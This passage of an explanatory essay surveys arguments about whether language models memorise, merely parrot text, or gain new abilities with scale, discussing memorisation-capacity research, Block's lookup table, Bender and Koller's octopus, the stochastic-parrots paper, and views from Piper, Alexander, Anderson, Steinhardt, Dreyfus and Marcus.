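Chollet revised his view in December 2024. He still described ordinary language models with the phrase "memorize, fetch, apply", but made an exception for OpenAI's o3, which writes out long working before it answers. The model had scored far above earlier ones on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet had designed so that memorised answers would help little. He concluded that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before.

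Kambhampati's position is less clear. In 2024 his group began to treat "large reasoning models" such as o1, o3's predecessor, as a separate class from the models that the column described. The group's *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that calling a model's written working "reasoning" or "thinking" may give people a false sense of what the model can do. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported on other research in which models did almost as well after researchers removed half of the written steps. These are good reasons to doubt that the working accurately records how a model gets its answer. They don't settle whether the model retrieves that answer, because it could write misleading working and still compute the answer.

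### How much models memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a network can store. The researchers trained networks on sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn. A network that has memorised a sequence assigns it a high probability, and a compression program can use those probabilities to write the sequence in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is a measure of how much the network has stored. As the researchers enlarged the training set, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

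The result was different with ordinary text. The networks memorised particular passages until they ran out of room, then stored less about individual passages and began to learn patterns that applied to many.

The largest network in the table of capacity measurements had about 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with a trillion means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000. Other researchers have also found lower values:

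- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of about 2 bits per parameter from Allen-Zhu and Li, who had networks memorise invented facts. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), reaching 2 bits takes 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 100 exposures give only 1 bit.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for networks that memorised random labels.
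- Nguyen and colleagues got 0.5 to 1 bit with random strings of zeros and ones. They counted a string only once the network predicted 90% of it correctly, which leaves out anything it had partly learned.

These estimates differ by a factor of about seven, but the researchers agree that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also found that networks get better at memorising with practice. After training on one set of random strings, their largest one-layer network could learn some new strings from a single exposure.

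It is harder than it looks to tell whether a model has memorised a particular text. A model may count correctly from 1 to 1,000 whether or not it saw that sequence in training. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) compares an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker relies less on memory, because knowing the language makes many of the words predictable. Ghosh and colleagues therefore ask how well a model could predict a text without having trained on it, and count only what it predicts beyond that as memorised. They report that, by this standard, the usual tests greatly exaggerate how much models memorise. They also found that models had to memorise some training examples to learn a language as well as possible. So a model that recites a passage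 word for word may also have learned the patterns behind it.

### Why the table doesn't fit

Block knew that his machine would be too large to build. He supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test uses a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was refuting a definition. He imagined a region of infinitely divisible matter where creatures the size of electrons do the recording. This is a fair reply about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't support the belief that an actual computer works from such a table.

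McDermott made a more careful estimate. He limited the judge to 500 characters per turn, mostly in common words, and still got 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. Fifty turns would require more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ branches. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently a multiplication error.) For comparison, he puts the volume of the observable universe at 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, which are cubes about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side.

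The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked in the other direction and asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could sustain. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, or 16.7 bits per second. After *t* seconds there are about 2^(16.7*t*) possible conversations, and the table needs at least one bit for each. A store of *S* bits therefore lasts

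*t* = log₂(*S*) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber then assumed that every Planck volume holds one bit, which he calls a gross overestimate, and allowed for the time signals take to cross the store. Under these assumptions, the table could cover about 27 seconds of conversation. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre could cover less than 6 seconds. More space helps very little, because the length of conversation covered grows only with the logarithm of the storage.

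*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses the table to argue that a computer could, in principle, pass the Turing test. People judge one another after a finite exchange, so a finite table could pass. Anyone who thinks that no real program could pass therefore has to argue that every such program would need too much time or memory, as the table does. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that. He also discusses a reply to Searle, that a compact program could pass only if it contained abstract concepts and some ability to learn and reason. He finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it.

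The same calculation is possible for a language model. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of only 20 tokens, about fifteen words. The number of possible inputs is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 trillion bits, or about 450 gigabytes. A table with a single yes-or-no answer for each input would need more than 10⁸¹ times as much storage. The exact capacity doesn't change the conclusion, because even if all 16 bits in a typical parameter stored something useful, the model would hold less than five times 450 gigabytes.

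Almost all of these inputs are gibberish, which a model could ignore. Using Shieber's figure of 5 bits per word, fifteen words of ordinary English carry about 75 bits, so there are roughly 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²², plausible inputs. A table covering only these inputs would still be about ten billion times too large. It would fit only if inputs were no longer than about eight words.

A model doesn't even have room for all the text it learned from. By the same estimate, the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro contain about 15 terabytes of information. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 0.7 terabytes, or roughly a twentieth of that. It could store many popular books and web pages, but most of what it learns from the rest must come from what different passages have in common.

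This argument depends on the number of entries in the table, not on how many steps a computation takes. It therefore doesn't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the number of steps needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT, or any similar claim about which problems are hard. A faster algorithm still couldn't fit 10⁹⁴ separate entries into 3.6 trillion bits.

### Shallow rules

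The count rules out a separate stored answer for every input. A model must therefore use the same parameters for many different inputs, but it could do so with either a general method or a large collection of crude shortcuts.

Yetman illustrates the table view with multiplication. A table that covers everything from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 has 144 entries and can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Long multiplication gives 156, and the same short procedure works for numbers of any length. A program could also fall between these two, by returning the nearest entry in its table or by combining a rule for the last digit with a rough estimate of the answer's size.

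| System | 7 × 8 | 13 × 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Table up to 12 × 12 | 56 | No answer |
| Table that returns the nearest entry | 56 | 144 |
| Rules for the last digit and rough size | A number near 56 that ends in 6 | A number near 156 that ends in 6 |
| Long multiplication | 56 | 156 |

The two-rule program is tiny, so the size argument doesn't apply to it. It would sometimes get 13 × 12 exactly right, and someone who tried only a few problems could mistake it for a program that multiplies.

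Language models can rely on shortcuts of this kind. Yetman describes a study of BERT, an early language model, on the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another. BERT tended to label the second sentence as following whenever it used only words from the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for many sentence pairs in the standard tests, but it also implies that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". BERT did badly on sentences that researchers had chosen to expose the shortcut.

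Block had suggested something similar for his own machine, which might save space by combining a few stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot, which looked for words such as "father" and returned a stock reply. McDermott objected that this changes the argument. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every possible name, while a program that saves the name in memory needs only one set but is no longer just looking things up. McDermott thought that nobody could shrink the table enough with simple tricks, and that anyone who tried seriously would end up doing ordinary AI research.

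Yetman also argues that approximate retrieval is a way of using representations, not an alternative to them, because the system has to represent the features that make inputs similar in order to find a similar entry. That seems right, but it matters which features the system uses. The translator that compares pairs of letters gets "kitty" right, but it would also answer *chaton* for "kitchen", which shares "ki", "it" and "en" with "kitten". A translator that grouped words by meaning would not make this mistake. Whether "approximate retrieval" implies a narrow limit on what a model can do therefore depends on how abstract the features are, which the phrase doesn't specify.

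A correct answer doesn't show which method produced it. Yetman imagines a woman, Maha, who has to collect her children from school on the way home by a route she has never driven. If she arrives with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or happened to live in a town where turning right at each junction leads to the school. To find out, one could block a road and see whether she still arrives, or look in the car for a map. Researchers test language models in similar ways when they alter familiar problems or examine a network's internal computations.

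## The view that a model is a parrot or an autocomplete

Some of the best-known critics of language models argue that a system trained only on text has had no chance to learn what the text is about. They do not think that the model looks up its answers. The linguist Emily Bender has defended this argument since 2020, and a paper she co-wrote in 2021 made it famous under the name "stochastic parrot". People who call chatbots autocomplete often mean something similar.

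### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use "form" for anything about language that someone can observe, such as marks on a page or the sounds of speech. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Meaning connects form to something outside language, namely whatever a speaker is trying to get across. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, meaning is a relation

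*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*.

On this definition, meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*, which takes more than knowing what the words normally mean. For example, anyone who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to work out that a China trip is a person who has recently been to China.

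Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Such a system receives many linguistic expressions but none of the communicative intents behind them, so they conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related. They cite Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, because each definition leads only to more Chinese words.

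Bender and Koller draw on Searle's Chinese room. Searle assumed that the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker, but Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their claim is partly about what such a system can do, so how systems perform can count against it.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time, O learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

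While A makes small talk, O does well, because replies to small talk only need to be coherent. Next A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about similar things, so O sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O cannot help. Bender and Koller remark that O would fail the Turing test here if the bear had not eaten A before she noticed the deception. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it A's request in December 2019.

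They also describe a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what the programs do when they run. They take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. Because the model is never given that function, they argue that it could not learn what the programs mean.

The octopus story combines two things that a learner might lack, the ability to recognize objects and the knowledge to give advice about them. O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and it is hard to see how text alone would help. But A only needed advice, and a person who has never been to the Moon can plan a walk there after reading enough about it. Text contains a great deal about how heavy coconuts are, how ropes behave and how to deal with a bear.

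How much this helps depends on the amount of text, which is very small in the story. At 10,000 words a day, A and B would need nearly seven million years to match the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They had presumably never discussed bears, which people discuss at length on the internet. Readers who feel sure that O could not help may be responding partly to how little O has heard, much as readers of Searle's story respond to how slowly the man works.

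Bender and Koller maintain that the amount of data makes no difference. That would follow if text carried no information about the world or about what people intend, but they say that what O learned is "a reflection of A and B's communicative intents". A reflection can be informative, just as starlight showed astronomers what stars are made of without their visiting one. Bender and Koller could reasonably answer that the astronomers had already studied the light of the same elements in a laboratory, and that a learner with only text has no laboratory. The question is then how much a learner can work out from the patterns in text without any outside point of comparison, which a definition of meaning can't settle.

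### The parrot paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell asked whether language models can be too big. They put environmental impact and financial cost first, and argued that the people least likely to benefit from the models would bear most of the harm.

Much of the paper concerns training data. OpenAI collected GPT-2's text by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. The compilers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. The paper warns that models trained on such data would repeat and amplify its prejudices, that extremists could fill message boards with generated posts from fake recruits, and that attackers could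 extract personal details from a model. It also describes how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* introduces the parrot in a passage about why people mistake generated text for communication. The paper argues that a reader always builds a partial picture of the writer and uses it to interpret the words. When a model produced the words, there is no intent behind them, and the meaning the reader finds is an illusion. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in training, based on how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

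Bender, Gebru and their colleagues distinguished newer networks from word tables like Shannon's, although their phrase "stitching together" sounds like a description of the tables. They wrote that n-gram models usually use five words or fewer of context, while newer networks use far more and can produce text that seems coherent over several paragraphs. Their paper therefore doesn't support the expectation that a chatbot will become incoherent after a sentence or two, as a phone's autocomplete does.

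"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" doubts that high test scores mean much, and asks whether researchers learn anything when a model manages to "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". Evidence from models of the time supported this suspicion. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added altered examples so that the giveaway words no longer pointed to one answer over the other. But the same suspicion can be raised about any score unless someone says in advance what result would count as more than cheating.

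The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio is sympathetic to the passage but finds some of its wording hard to defend. In *🎯🦜* (2026), he goes through it line by line. He concedes that much of the internet is people sharing thoughts with listeners, but he defends the claim that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" by distinguishing the words from the intent behind them. He has the most trouble with the claim that the text is produced without a model of the reader's mind, because companies now use people's ratings to fit the output to an imagined reader.

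### What Bender and Mitchell say now

In a 2026 blog post, Mitchell applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" to language models, but not to AI in general or to the larger systems that developers build around the models. She says such a parrot reproduces small spans of its training text, chosen by how probable they are after the preceding text, rather than playing the training text back word for word. For Mitchell, one purpose of the phrase is to stop people from inferring intelligence from fluent writing.

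*on flocks*, another piece on Salvaggio's website, describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, in which models use tools to carry out tasks. It proposes "stochastic flocks" as a replacement.

Bender applies the label more broadly. *Media*, a list of interviews on her university website, includes one that the Swiss broadcaster RTS ran in July 2025, with a headline quoting her as calling AI a stochastic parrot without the faculty of reasoning. It also includes an IEEE Spectrum interview of 30 June 2026 headlined "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'", which shows that people still argue over the phrase.

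Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program. ELIZA swapped pronouns and added stock phrases, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that nobody who saw the rules would think the program understood. To his shock, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Bender grants that current models are more complex, but holds that at a fundamental level they too only manipulate linguistic form. People make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, and they do this reflexively even when there isn't one.

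Bender makes the same point in the slides for a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, under the heading "The meaning is not in the text". In one example, a person wondering whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining. The other person answers yes, and later denies having recommended the umbrella. The word "yes" alone does not determine what the speaker committed to. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, June 2026) advises writers to describe computer systems by what people build and use them to do, and to avoid cognitive metaphors.

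The warning that readers may imagine a mind behind a system's text is well founded, since people confided in ELIZA, which followed a few simple rules. The warning applies when someone judges a system by how its text reads. People can see that a program passes its tests or that a sum is correct without imagining a mind.

It is less clear whether the parrot view predicts anything. In a footnote to the encyclopedia article, Bender argues that claims about a model's capabilities, which rest on particular tests, remain unsupported without a theory of how the system does better than chance. Her "alternative hypothesis" is that the system outputs likely words and the testers interpret this as reasoning. Asking for such a theory is reasonable, but people can establish that something works before they know how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained its effect.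 The alternative hypothesis also fits any test result, good or bad, unless Bender specifies which tasks a system cannot solve by outputting likely words.

She has sometimes been more definite. In a 2024 lecture, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told students that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that they might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball. She may mean that a model does not aim at the truth, which is compatible with any level of accuracy. But her comparison is wrong as a prediction of how accurate models are. A Magic 8 Ball is a toy that shows a random reply when shaken, whatever the question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 92.6% of school arithmetic problems right before any post-training, while someone guessing whole numbers would get almost none.

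### Seven claims under one name

Part of the difficulty is that people who call a model a stochastic parrot may be making quite different claims. At least seven are in circulation:

| What the speaker may mean | Kind of claim | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model works from counts of which words follow which | Empirical | The size that a table of counts would need |
| Nothing in the model amounts to reasoning | Empirical if the speaker says what reasoning requires | What the network computes |
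| Its skills are surface patterns that fail on unfamiliar problems | Empirical | Tests with new or altered problems |
| It cannot take in anything new after training | Empirical | Whether it uses information in the prompt |
| It cannot answer for what it tells people | Social standing | Decisions by people and courts |
| It has no goals of its own | Partly empirical | Behaviour over long tasks |
| It lacks consciousness or a soul | Not testable by what it does | Nothing that a model could do |

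Current language models do not get their probabilities from a table of counts. A table covering texts as long as the ones they take as input would not fit in any computer. A language model does fit the definition of a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present state, if the state includes all the text the model currently has as input. But that definition applies however the probabilities are computed.

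A model can use new facts or worked examples in its prompt, so the claim that models cannot take in anything new is true only of their parameters. If the model then answers correctly, a critic who says this is not real learning is disagreeing about what the word "learning" means.

The 2021 paper suggests distinguishing communicative intent from mere control of a model's style by asking whether the system, or the organisation behind it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Salvaggio's understanding of the phrase likewise combines fluent text with a lack of informed intention and accountability. It matters who is accountable for a medical answer or a news story, but a lack of accountability doesn't imply any limit on a model's ability. Even a model that never made a mistake would still be a parrot in this sense.

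The claims about goals and consciousness become untestable in a similar way. An experimenter can check whether a model sticks to a plan over several hours. If it does, somebody can still say that the goal was not really the model's own, and no further behaviour would settle the question. The view that models have no inner life may be correct, but it gives no reason to expect them to write worse software or proofs.

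People who call a model a parrot or an autocomplete may be making a claim about surface patterns, consciousness or accountability. Because the same phrase covers all three, a speaker can start with surface patterns, meet a counterexample, and switch to consciousness without noticing. Opponents, in turn, can show that a model doesn't work from word counts and wrongly assume that this also answers the worry about accountability.

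### The reply from post-training

Kelsey Piper, the columnist at The Argument who collected the GPT-2 samples, says people coined the phrase for models that had only learned to predict text. She calls its use for ChatGPT or Claude "highbrow misinformation". She takes the term from Joseph Heath, who uses it for claims that are seldom strictly false but mislead educated readers.

One of her arguments is that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request. She asks why it can produce the least likely next token if all it can do is produce the most likely one. A defender of the autocomplete picture can easily answer that surprising text is what is likely to follow a request for surprising text. But if "likely" adjusts to any request, then saying that a model produces likely text doesn't rule out any particular reply.

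Post-training matters more for Bender and Koller's argument, which covers only systems trained on string prediction. In their Java example, the model never finds out what any program does. When developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write software, they can run its programs and reward the ones that pass. The training then depends on what the programs do as well as how they look. Human ratings also carry some crude information about what people wanted when they typed a request. Bender and Koller wrote that reconstructing intents is hopeless without "a means of hypothesizing and testing" them. Post-training supplies a limited means of testing, so their argument does not apply unchanged to post-trained models.

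Piper writes that people will best predict Claude's behaviour on almost any computer task by asking what a very smart, very motivated human would do. One reader called this hyperbolic and asked whether she would give Claude a credit card and let it book a trip. Piper's picture is also a small one, and it can lead people to overestimate the model, because they will expect a model that can repair a video game to have the ordinary judgement of a person who can.

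### Hammers striking strings

Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner describe a common mistake they call the redescription fallacy, in which someone redescribes a system in simple, low-level terms and concludes that it cannot have some higher-level ability. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is only a set of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think, because it is only neurons firing. The conclusion follows only if nothing that fits the low-level description could have the ability.

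Tyler Austin Harper's article in *The Atlantic* contains no such premise, at least in the passages that Piper quotes. It concludes that models do not think because they make "statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Bender and Koller avoid the fallacy by supplying the premise that text contains too little information for anyone to recover meaning from it, though that premise may be false.

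"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) says that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". How much this limits the models depends on which tasks those are. A program that checks mathematical proofs manipulates only form, and its verdicts are still correct. If every task with a written answer can be approached in this way, the claim rules out nothing that a chatbot might do. Bender and Koller's claims were easier to refute when they named particular tasks, such as responding to the bear attack or completing the words "three plus five equals".

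### The goal of training and the process it produces

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related objection in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* to the readers who told Piper that tuned models still predict tokens. He thinks they confuse the goal a system was optimised for with the process that the optimisation produced. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about sex or survival, and a monk can use a brain shaped for reproduction to choose celibacy. Similarly, training a network to predict the next token leaves open what happens inside it when it predicts.

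In his main example, Claude does predict a token, the one that ends a line of text. To do this well, a network has to track how many characters the line already contains and compare that number with the usual width. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents these quantities as positions on helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by a kind of rotation. This calculation is based on the length of the line, not on how often a line break follows a particular word.

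Alexander admits that the comparison with evolution is "slightly off". Evolution was the outermost process that shaped people, so its counterpart is the company that designs a model. Next-token prediction corresponds to an inner process, which he identifies as predictive coding. On that theory, the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will deliver next. This comparison is closer but assumes more, because predictive coding is only one theory of how the brain learns, while hardly anyone in this debate doubts that evolution shaped the brain.

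Bender distrusts all such comparisons. In the encyclopedia article, she recounts how earlier writers compared the nervous system to the technology of their day, first hydraulic machinery, then a piano, then telephone wiring. She regards a tweet by OpenAI's Sam Altman, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", as an attempt to deflect criticism. The history of these comparisons is a reason for caution about predictive coding, but the process that training produces can still differ from the training goal.

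Even the simpler version has limits. Evolution also optimised oak trees and jellyfish for reproduction, and neither can do algebra. If the goal doesn't reveal the process, then it gives no more reason to expect reasoning than to rule it out. Evolution also gives sparse feedback, since only the number of descendants an organism leaves counts in the end. Pretraining scores a network on every token and adjusts its parameters to match, so the process has less room to diverge from the goal. Goals also influence the behaviour that results. People crave sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, so it would not be surprising if models made errors that follow the probabilities of words.

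The comparison is weakest on the point Bender and Koller cared about most. Their octopus was already an excellent predictor, and they expected it to fail because it had nothing to predict except messages. A brain predicts sensations, which come directly from the world, while a network in pretraining predicts what people wrote about the world. Alexander mentions the difference between tokens and sense-data but leaves it for a later essay. Post-training narrows this gap for programs, because a computer can run them and detect crashes, but a design for a coconut catapult is harder to check because somebody has to build it.

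## The view that greater scale produces different abilities

People who explain a model by comparing it to a small device, or to a parrot, usually assume that a larger version would have the same limits. Others think that an increase in size can bring abilities that no smaller version has, and they can point to similar cases in physics.

### Sugar and uranium

The classic statement of this view is *More Is Different*, by the physicist Anderson (1972). He accepts that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, including minds and bodies, but denies that someone who knew those laws could work out everything else from them. He argues that each level needs its own laws and concepts, so psychology is not applied biology, and biology is not applied chemistry.

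Ammonia is one of Anderson's examples. The molecule is a shallow pyramid with three hydrogen atoms at the base and a nitrogen atom at the top. The laws of physics do not favour either side of the base, and the nitrogen flips between them tens of billions of times a second, so on average the molecule has no preferred side. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, could also exist in a mirror-image form, but it is too large to flip, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. Permanent handedness appears as molecules get bigger, although the laws stay the same. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and he offered it as the start of a general theory of how differences in quantity become differences in kind.

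Uranium is a more dramatic example. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which either split other nuclei or escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escape. If every 100 splits lead to 99 more, the reaction has died out after 1,000 rounds. If they lead to 101 more, it is about 21,000 times as large as when it started.

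These examples refute the general principle that more of the same can never produce anything new. They don't show that any particular thing will change when it gets bigger. A large lump of lead, for example, is as inert as a small one. Physicists can calculate how much uranium a chain reaction needs, but nobody has a comparable theory that predicts how large a language model must be to learn to write a proof.

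### Sutton's lesson and Gwern's hypothesis

The case for scale in AI comes mostly from the history of the field. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that researchers keep trying to build human expertise into their programs, which keep losing to general methods that improve with more computation. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* recounts his chess example, in which brute-force search on special hardware beat programs that relied on chess knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it defeated the world champion in 1997, though its designers had also given it much advice from grandmasters.

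Sutton's lesson is about search and learning in general, and he does not think language models are a good example of it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end because they learn by imitating people, not from their own experience while in use.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a more specific argument about language models in "The Scaling Hypothesis", published in 2020 shortly after GPT-3. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that works at large sizes, training larger networks will produce more sophisticated behaviour without anyone designing it. A network that learns to predict text starts with easy patterns, such as which letters and words are common, and then picks up grammar. Most of its remaining errors occur where the right prediction depends on knowledge or reasoning, so it has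 to acquire some of both to reduce its loss further.

Suppose a single token names the murderer in a detective novel of 100,000 tokens. If a network solves the mystery and raises the probability of the right name from 10% to 90%, its loss on that token falls by about 2.2, but its average loss over the whole book falls by only 0.00002. Gwern could use this example to explain why a tiny improvement in loss might reflect an important new ability. But a critic could reply that the network might improve just as much by learning a few more place names, so we couldn't tell from the average alone which had happened.

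### When to trust trends and when to trust thought experiments

In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt borrowed Anderson's title for a series of essays called "More Is Different for AI". Steinhardt's *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* uses "emergence" for a qualitative change that comes from greater scale, whether sudden or gradual. ("ML" is machine learning.)

One of his cases is machine translation. IBM did not publish its first statistical model until 1988, nearly forty years after Warren Weaver suggested the idea. IBM trained the model on 2.87 million sentences, and in 1981 a gigabyte of storage still cost over $100,000. By 1990 the price had fallen to about $9,000. In a later case, GPT-3's score on a translation test rose from 5 to 25 between the versions with roughly 100 million and 400 million parameters, although nobody had trained it specifically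 to translate from a few examples in the prompt. (Researchers dispute whether jumps like this are as abrupt as they look.)

Most machine learning researchers predict the future by extending measured trends. Steinhardt is sympathetic to this approach but thinks it undermines itself, because repeated breaks in trends are themselves a trend. He dates four breaks to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021 and expects them to become more frequent. He admits that the list probably reflects selection bias and a tendency to notice recent events, and four dates chosen by one person are weak evidence of a trend.

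In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) adds thought experiments to two more familiar guides to future AI systems, current systems and human beings. Trends are the better guide to things people already measure, and Steinhardt argues in another essay in the series that findings about today's networks often carry over surprisingly far. Thought experiments are more useful for behaviour that no current system shows, since there is no trend to extend.

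A reader objected that Steinhardt had given no evidence that philosophical reasoning predicts better. Steinhardt replied that he had not claimed it does. He guessed that the usual mix in the field was 95% empirical evidence and 5% philosophy, and he recommended something closer to an even split. His own mix was 70% evidence, and he considered 30% evidence reasonable too.

In the thought experiments he has in mind, readers imagine a system much better than today's at achieving a goal, whereas with the small pictures they imagine something simpler than today's systems. Both leave out nearly all the detail of a real network, so his thought experiments can mislead people too, probably by making them expect too much.

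### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, compared the research to climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber can report steady progress all the way up. But the tallest known tree is about 116 metres high, and the moon is more than three million times that distance away, so the progress doesn't show whether the method will ever work.

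Dreyfus thought AI was in this position because the programs of his day worked from explicit facts and rules, while people rely on bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation. He doubted that anyone could write these down. A program with a million facts needs rules for picking out the relevant ones, then further rules for applying those rules, so adding facts makes the problem worse.

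He died in 2017, before the first GPT model, so his view of current systems is unknown. His argument about rules doesn't apply to them directly, because nobody writes down the rules that a language model follows. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart were more hopeful about neural networks, though they suspected that a network might need the size, architecture and initial wiring of a human brain to generalise as people do. The comparison with the tree is still a fair objection to assuming that a rising line on a chart will keep rising, but it works because everyone can see that trees have tops. Anyone who uses it against language models has to give a reason to think that their abilities also have a limit, and say roughly where it is.

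The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has tried to give such a reason. In the 1990s he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. When he gave them odd numbers, their answers still ended in 0. A person would have guessed the rule "copy the input", but the networks had not learned to copy the last digit because it never changed in training. Training them on more even numbers would not have helped. In a 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he added that scaling laws are only observed regularities that might stop holding, and that they measure how well a network predicts words rather than how well it understands them.

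Marcus has concluded that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, such as ordinary computer programs. In July 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 supported this position, because they do better when they can write and run code. He repeated his conclusion in The New York Times in September 2025, after the release of GPT-5, and urged developers to rely less on scaling and borrow ideas from cognitive science, including explicit world models and some built-in knowledge.

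A network that writes a program and hands it to an interpreter is indeed a hybrid of the sort he recommends. But his objection then applies mainly to networks without tools, and most of the systems people use can run code. The network also has to work out what program to write, which is often the hard part.

Another complaint is that "scale" labels abilities without explaining them. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same complaint about "emergence" in 2007. Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can't make any new predictions. The same is true of scale if people use it to account for every ability a model has, and say the model is still too small whenever it lacks one. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect abilities to keep increasing, even though they say that developers grow AI systems rather than build them and don't know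 why the resulting numbers work as they do. The lack of an explanation is a good reason to be modest about predicting what will come next, but it isn't evidence that abilities will stop increasing.

### Five things called scale

Part of the vagueness comes from the word itself, since people use "scale" for at least five quantities.

| What grows | Example | What the increase provides |
|---|---|---|
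| Parameters | 284 billion in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.6 trillion in V4-Pro | More room to store facts and procedures |
| Training data | 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2, 33 trillion for V4-Pro | More varied text to learn from |
| Training computation | About 10²⁵ operations to pretrain V4-Pro | Larger networks, longer training or both |
| Computation per answer | Thousands of tokens of working before a reply | More steps on one question |
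| Agents | Many copies of a model working at once | More attempts and a division of labour |

The first three are linked by a rule of thumb. If *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* the number of training tokens, pretraining takes about

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

operations. Two of the six operations process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. For V4-Pro this gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴.

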